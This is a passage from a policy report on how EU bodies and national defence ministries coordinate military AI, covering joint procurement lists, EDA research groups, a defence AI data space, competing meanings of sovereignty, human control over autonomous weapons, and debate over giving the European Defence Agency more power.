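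The 18 opportunities of November 2024 included AI as one of four research subjects, alongside autonomous systems, quantum technologies and space. In a short entry, the Agency called for trust in AI, shared data for research, and work on testing, certification and standards, but did not propose buying anything.

Loitering munitions were on the same list and got much further. Eighteen ministries signed a letter of intent on them. By September 2025 they had a business case that allows 16 states to start buying together, according to the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2025*. Ministers also signed letters on air and missile defence, electronic warfare and a future warship, but not on AI. Unlike munitions, AI is not a product that ministries can order in bulk by adding up how many each needs.

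Ministers received the next report on 17 November 2026 and endorsed eight opportunities. Five are for equipment: cruise missiles, long-range rocket artillery, unmanned ground vehicles, defences against small drones, and long-range air defence interceptors. The other three are strategic enablers: early warning from space, strategic air transport, and a European Secure Defence Cloud.

None of the eight items on the 2026 list is AI itself, although self-driving ground vehicles and systems that track drone swarms will need a lot of it. The 2024 list had a separate category for research and the 2026 list has none, so quantum technologies disappeared too. AI's removal therefore doesn't prove that ministries have lost interest in it.

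The 2026 report also found that ministries increasingly agree on priorities, but that acquisition, in the European Defence Agency's words, "remains largely national" and ministries often arrange cooperation only after making their national decisions. In 2020, the first CARD report had already found that only a few ministries considered multinational development an essential part of their planning.

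Timing matters for AI because a joint purchase is less useful to a country once its soldiers have learned to use one company's software and its technicians have connected it to national networks. France announced its framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026, ten months before ministers received the CARD report. The Agency wants ministries to consider cooperation early in each programme, while they still have a choice.

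### Research groups, experiments and tests

The Agency runs 15 research groups, known as CapTechs, in which national experts meet companies and researchers. Each covers a field such as missiles, radar or simulation. If several ministries like an idea from a group, they can pay for it as an ad hoc project. At the end of 2025 the Agency had 52 research projects running and 82 under negotiation, with a combined value of €788 million, though only some of them concern AI.

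The Agency spreads its AI work across several groups, none of which deals only with AI. The missiles group is studying uses of AI, and the communications group plans a study of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The simulation group has launched a project on AI-based prototyping of stealth drones and is studying AI forecasts of weather on Earth and in space. Under a separate contract, the Agency is also looking at AI in air combat. This arrangement keeps the work close to the equipment that will use it, but several groups could solve the same testing problem separately, which is a good argument for common terms and methods.

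Joint research matters most to the smaller ministries. According to the 2024 CARD report, two member states accounted for more than 80 per cent of declared spending on defence research and technology. Through joint projects, the other 25 can take part in research they could hardly afford alone.

The Hub for European Defence Innovation works on a shorter timescale. It ran a project on AI in wargaming in 2024 and tested AI decision support for air and missile defence in 2025. When drones and missiles attack at the same time, a commander has to decide quickly which to shoot at first and with what. This kind of software can rank the threats and suggest a weapon for each. The Hub treats the work as a proof of concept that will inform later experiments, so ministries can't order a system yet.

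In another trial, the Hub brought 108 experts from 22 countries to two Italian Army sites near Rome to test autonomous systems for carrying supplies. The main result was a guide for ministries buying such systems. Its influence is modest but practical, because procurement officials working to a deadline may well copy requirements that someone else has already tested.

The Agency has been linking national test centres since its foundation. In 2020 it studied what these centres lacked and found important gaps in the testing of autonomous systems. Its strategy for 2025–2035 is a longer-term response to these gaps, and in October 2026 the Agency again called for closer cooperation on testing. Such cooperation requires ministries to open their test ranges to others and accept results from abroad. If a ministry insists on repeating every trial at home, a company gains little from having passed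 the same test in another member state.

The Agency also manages 42 European Defence Fund projects for the Commission, not all of them about AI. They are worth about €7 million each on average, and small and mid-sized companies and research organisations lead nearly all of them. The Commission sets the calls for proposals and picks the winners, so the Agency gains more knowledge of what companies are developing than control over it.

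### Sharing data

Data is probably the hardest thing to ask a defence ministry to share. Training a model to recognise an enemy tank takes many images of it, from different seasons and sensors, and a single army may not have enough. But sharing these images can reveal where an army's aircraft flew and how well its cameras work.

The Agency has designed a Defence AI Data Space. In January 2026 it presented a blueprint that covers secure data sharing, control over the data and the conditions for using them, according to the announcement of the European Defence Agency's *Webinar* (2026). The blueprint also illustrates how existing EU rules on data sharing could apply to defence. NetLaw describes the data space as federated, meaning that states connect their own systems instead of putting all their data in a central store.

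A northern ministry might have thermal images of a tank in snow, while a southern one has images of the same tank in dry heat. In a federated system, each could keep its images on its own servers and decide which other states may train models on them. Both would first have to label the images the same way. If one ministry writes "tank" and the other writes the exact model, somebody has to relabel thousands of images. A common taxonomy would save that work if ministries adopt it before they build their collections.

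The Agency aims to fully deploy a military data space by 2030 and wants armies to be able to share information without relying on American technology, according to Digital Watch's *EU plans a secure military data space by 2030*. Militarnyi's *EU to Create Its Own Defense Data-Sharing Platform Without the U.S* reports that the date comes from an Agency presentation reviewed by the news site Euractiv. Until now, each state has used its preferred providers. The 2030 target leaves ministries about four years to agree on access rules and connect some of their most sensitive systems, and any of them can decide to stay out.

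The European Secure Defence Cloud is at an earlier stage. It would supply the computers on which ministries store data and run models, whereas a data space consists largely of rules and connections. The cloud is currently on the CARD list of opportunities and could become a project under PESCO or an EU funding programme.

Some states already have their own systems, such as Germany's central platform and France's supercomputer at Suresnes. A European cloud would have to connect to these systems or take over some of their work. A small state without such a system has much more reason to join.

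## Where national and EU priorities agree and diverge

National ministries and EU bodies now use very similar language about human control, sovereignty, data, standards and planning in military AI. Shared funding for these priorities is far more limited, and each ministry still chooses the AI its own soldiers use.

### Human control and autonomous weapons

The closest thing to a common EU position on human control comes from the EU Military Committee, which is made up of the chiefs of defence of all 27 member states. The member states agreed the committee's advice on AI on 19 May 2025, and it appears in the European External Action Service's *Military Advice on the Artificial Intelligence Practical Implementation Roadmap* (2025). The committee holds that AI can "support but not replace human judgment in targeting" and that people must check the results, especially estimates of collateral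 damage (the likely harm to civilians and their property).

The committee also warns against banning military AI systems too early, because a ban could stop EU forces from developing defences against Russian or Chinese weapons. It wants governments to study the legal, strategic and operational effects first.

France, Germany and the Netherlands can all accept this, partly because the committee doesn't specify when the human judgement has to happen. Suppose a drone searches a ten-kilometre square for two hours and attacks any enemy soldier it recognises. An officer has chosen the area, the time and the type of target, but nobody approves individual strikes. The drone follows fixed rules and doesn't learn.

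The German ministry's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon includes learning without human influence, so this drone falls outside the category that Germany wants to outlaw. The ministry's rules on human control would still apply, and would be stricter in a city. The French ethics committee might accept the drone, because the officer has set the kinds of limits it asked for. Under the Dutch position, whether the drone is acceptable depends on whether anyone could use it lawfully, and it would probably fail that test if it can't recognise a soldier who is surrendering.

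The European Parliament takes a harder line and calls for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the Parliament's research service (Clapp, 2025). The Parliament can't impose this on a defence ministry. The Military Committee leaves room for a ban after a full assessment, so the two bodies disagree about timing as well as substance.

Limits are firmer where EU money is involved. Clapp explains that, under its rules, the European Defence Fund should not pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over decisions to select and strike people. Early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures can still qualify for funding. The drone in the example would probably lose its EU funding, but its maker could develop it under a national contract. Governments and lawyers still disagree about what "meaningful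 human control" means.

The Military Committee's advice has less force than the Fund's rules. It contributes to a plan for AI in the EU's foreign policy and EU-led missions, so it doesn't govern what national armies buy or how they use what they buy.

### Three meanings of "sovereign"

Governments and EU bodies all want "sovereign" AI, but they use the word in at least three ways. It can mean that a country makes and controls the technology, or that Europe does. It can also mean that a ministry can run and change a system without anyone else's permission, wherever the system comes from.

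Suppose the Dutch defence ministry wants to run a language model on its own classified computers to summarise intelligence reports, and has offers from a Dutch, a French and an American company.

| Supplier | National sovereignty | European sovereignty | Sovereignty as control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Yes | Yes | Only if the ministry gets its own copy and the right to change it |
| French | No | Yes | Only on the same terms |
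| American | No | No | Possible on the same terms, but US export rules could cut off updates |

A supplier's nationality is a poor guide to how much control a defence ministry has over an AI model. If a Dutch company keeps the model on its own servers and alone can modify it, the ministry may depend more on that company than it would on an American one that hands over a complete copy. The copy would keep working even if relations with Washington broke down, though it would soon be out of date.

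French policy contains all three meanings. The 2026 decision on essential security interests mostly protects national sovereignty, while the Asgard supercomputer, which has an American partner, relies on control. Germany's preference for open standards and the Dutch requirement that the ministry be able to export its data are also about control. The Military Committee is more concerned about Europe as a whole. Civilian technology companies have developed most generative AI and foundation models, and the committee fears that this weakens the EU's strategic autonomy, meaning its ability to act without depending on others.

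EU funds mostly follow the European meaning. Most require products to come predominantly from companies established in the EU or associated countries, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026). The funds also have rules on who may change a product's design and who owns the intellectual property, which partly reflect the third meaning.

National defence ministries have often spent their own money outside the EU. From the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 until June 2023, 78 per cent of member states' defence purchases came from outside the EU, including 63 per cent from the United States. These figures cover all military equipment, and other ways of counting produce different shares. But they suggest that ministries gave limited weight to European sovereignty when they needed equipment quickly. Many considered European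 manufacturers too slow or short of capacity.

European sovereignty is also less attractive to a small state, for which it often means depending on a company in a larger one. According to the European Defence Agency's *Kallas presses EDA to move from support to leadership in EU defence* (2026), Joachim Pohlmann, who heads the Belgian defence minister's private office, told the Agency's annual conference in January 2026 that smaller states would still rely on larger ones' willingness to work together. He added that Belgium's small, innovative companies couldn't take part without common standards.

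### Data and standards

Ministries broadly agree that better access to data would improve military AI. The Military Committee's proposed roadmap puts data standardisation in the first phase, before any flagship projects. But it is much easier to agree on how to label images than to share them, partly because sharing them could reveal how well an army's sensors work.

Training data also has commercial value. If the German ministry shared its drone footage, a company in another member state could train a product that competes with Helsing's. Some footage may come from an ally that forbids Germany to pass it on. The ministry with the best collection has the least to gain from sharing, unless others offer something in return.

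The European Court of Auditors found that the Agency has been unable to report consistently on joint equipment purchases since 2022 because ministries don't give it complete figures. Some of this may be due to poor record-keeping rather than secrecy, but the Council also withheld the technical annex when it released the Military Committee's advice on AI in July 2025. The same governments seem very unlikely to pool raw combat footage any time soon. Their agreement on data is therefore mostly verbal, though the Agency has put some money into the design of a data space.

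National and EU aims are closest on standards, but the agreement centres on NATO. The Military Committee wants EU-wide standards "aligned with NATO frameworks" and gives the Agency a supporting role. It also wants member states to align with NATO through a more focused dialogue on AI, to avoid duplicating work.

Soldiers from the 23 EU member states that are also in NATO have to work with American, British and Norwegian forces, and a system that meets only an EU standard might not connect to an ally's network. NATO has had an AI strategy since 2021. Its 2024 revision aims to speed up adoption, make allies' systems work together and promote responsible use. The German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* points out that even the Agency's TAID white paper refers to NATO's principles of responsible use.

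Those principles include reliability and the ability to trace how a system reached its output. They don't specify how many vehicles out of 100 a drone must find before it is reliable enough for a ministry to buy. Someone still has to write that test, and the Agency could do so without competing with NATO. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, which are outside the alliance, would be particularly interested in the result.

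### Common priorities

Member states have identified nine priority capability areas for defence, one of which combines cyber, AI and electronic warfare. In the European External Action Service's *Annual Progress Report on the Implementation of the Strategic Compass* (2026), Kallas reports that groups of states called capability coalitions are working on these areas, with lead nations driving the process and the Agency supporting them.

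Outsiders cannot easily find out who leads on AI. The European External Action Service's *EU military capabilities explained* (2026) describes the coalitions without naming a lead country for any area. It states that every member state decides its own role and contribution. A government can therefore join the AI coalition, attend its meetings and contribute no money.

Combining AI with cyber and electronic warfare also makes this priority hard to measure, because a ministry's purchase of radio jammers falls within it whether or not the jammers contain any AI.

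Ministries have many ways to find out where their priorities overlap. The nine areas are in addition to the 22 Capability Development Priorities, which date from 2023, and CARD's eight opportunities. Conor Kirwan, the Agency's project officer for that list, wrote in its annual report for 2025 that "all roads must lead to Rome", meaning that new initiatives should link back to the 22 priorities. The Agency also runs an online platform, which it says has over 400 projects and 50 capability needs, where governments can look for partners.

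EU member states lack a process that turns a common priority into national orders. In NATO, allies agree on common goals and scenarios, work out what forces these require, and divide the requirements among themselves. The EU largely starts from what each state says it needs. The European Court of Auditors warns that this can lead to duplication and lasting gaps.

The EU Military Staff has proposed a new planning process that would cover the full range of military operations, not just the crisis missions the EU has traditionally planned for. In 2025 it listed member states' shortfalls across this full range for the first time. The new process still needs the states' agreement.

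### Is the Agency's design to blame?

The case for giving the Agency more power rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Ministries make their own AI plans first.
2. The Agency can't oblige them to change those plans.
3. The plans therefore stay apart.
4. More power for the Agency would bring them together.

Kallas has made the most prominent public case for a stronger Agency. In January 2026 she said that it needed to lead, and told governments that if they wanted a strong Agency they should "provide the necessary means". She wanted it to become a hub for defence innovation, including AI. The European Parliament's research service has estimated that the lack of common action on defence spending costs between €18 billion and €57 billion a year.

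Denk also wants a "re-engineered agency", but he calls the member states its shareholders and wants them to stay in control. Jens Plötner, state secretary in the German defence ministry, said more bluntly at the January conference that "hard core defence will remain intergovernmental." The European Defence Agency nevertheless lists Plötner and the Swedish defence minister, Pål Jonson, among those who said member states support a stronger Agency. Germany seems to want an Agency with more staff and better services but no power to overrule a national ministry.

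#### Who planned first

Timing could explain why national priorities diverge from the Agency's only in France's case. The Dutch and German ministries wrote their plans after the Agency's and could have built on it, but there is little sign that they did.

NATO is a bigger reason than timing for the divergence between national and EU priorities, at least for Germany, which looks to the alliance first for standards. Timing matters more for individual purchases, since a ministry that already has a working system has little reason to start again with partners.

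#### Whether binding rules would be enough

The best evidence against the current design is the shortfall in joint spending. In November 2007, ministers on the Agency's Steering Board agreed that 35 per cent of equipment purchases and 20 per cent of spending on defence research and technology should be joint, but neither benchmark became a binding national target. Both shares stayed below their benchmarks through 2021, when they were about 18 and 7 per cent.

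Binding commitments don't guarantee success. PESCO's members have made legally binding commitments to plan, develop and invest together. It produced 83 projects between 2017 and 2025, of which 74 were still running, though some had only just started. Each government decides which projects to join, so a ministry can take part without giving up its preferred national programme.

Like the Agency, NATO is intergovernmental. It decides by consensus and can't fine an ally that falls short, yet its planning influences defence ministries more than the Agency's does. By 2025 every EU member of the alliance had reached the target of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence. That took 11 years, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine contributed, so NATO's planning doesn't fully explain the increase. Still, an organisation without power over its members can influence them if it gives each a specific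 task and they believe their security depends on it. The EU could give each member specific tasks without changing the Agency's legal powers.

#### Why plans stay apart

Industrial interests would probably survive any reform of the Agency. The European Court of Auditors describes the European defence industry as dominated by "national champions" that mainly serve their domestic markets. A government that has supported such a company wants it to win orders. Companies do work across borders when it suits them. France's Mistral, for example, has teamed up with Germany's Helsing to develop military AI, which didn't require the French and German defence ministries to agree on a common plan.

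Even if the Steering Board could order ministries to share training data, Article 346 would still let a state withhold it on security grounds.

National and EU priorities also diverge on speed. In its quickest recent success, on loitering munitions, the Agency took most of a year to add up demand and prepare a business case, before any joint purchase. France hopes to buy some AI in weeks. On 12 October 2026 the Council adopted a new EU programme for fast innovation by small and medium-sized companies (Council of the EU, *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation*, 2026). Its budget is €115 million, less than half of AMIAD's reported budget.

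Part of the trouble may be a lack of political will. ntv's *Analyse offenbart Lücken in Verteidigungsfähigkeit der EU* (2026), which covers the readiness report of September 2026, describes serious weaknesses in areas such as drones and ammunition, and an apparent lack of commitment within the EU to fixing them. Kallas again urged governments to do more. This could be read as evidence that the Agency needs more power, or that governments wouldn't grant it.

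The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, says national control of defence may hinder a common European approach to military AI. It also criticises EU strategy papers for making no specific recommendations on the subject, which the EU could do without new powers. Beyond the Horizon, another think tank, thinks the Agency is becoming a better coordinator but finds no proof yet that cooperation produces large forces, industrial depth or rapid delivery.

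#### Whether money works better than advice

The European Defence Fund pays companies to cooperate with foreign partners, an incentive that an Agency white paper does not offer. A project normally needs partners from at least three member states, and by April 2026 the Commission had selected 281 projects.

One group of AI projects from the Fund's 2021 call includes work on frugal learning, which means training a model to perform well with little data and energy. This is useful when an army has only a few images of a new enemy vehicle. The Fund can bring together researchers from several countries to work on a problem all their armies share. But if the method succeeds, each ministry will need less data from its neighbours, which could make it easier to keep national AI programmes separate.

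The Fund has even less effect on purchases, because each ministry decides afterwards whether to buy the product. Its spending on AI is also modest, as it reserves only 4 to 8 per cent of its annual budget for disruptive technologies, of which AI is one. That share of the full €7.3 billion is between €292 million and €584 million over seven years, compared with €2 billion for AI alone in France's current seven-year plan. Other Fund projects also include some AI, so the Fund's total spending on it is uncertain. The Fund has brought research groups closer together, but there is little sign that it has changed the ministries' own plans.

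Security Action for Europe (SAFE) offers member states up to €150 billion in cheap loans, generally on condition that they buy together, and the Commission has mentioned AI as a possible use. Nineteen states applied, including France. Germany and the Netherlands, which can already borrow cheaply, did not.

#### What more power could do

Giving the EDA more power would help most where ministries already want the same thing but each is waiting for the others to act. If the Council let the Steering Board require all ministries to accept test results from approved centres in other member states, the maker of the drone-video software could test it once instead of repeating trials in every country. Ministries would give up little, since they could still refuse to buy the software, and Germany already wants common standards with few national additions.

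A power to choose the language model that all 27 armies use would be harder to use. France would probably invoke Article 346, states with their own AI companies would resist, and the model might be out of date before the dispute was settled. Governments would also have to agree to create that power, and Plötner's remark gives little reason to think that Germany would.
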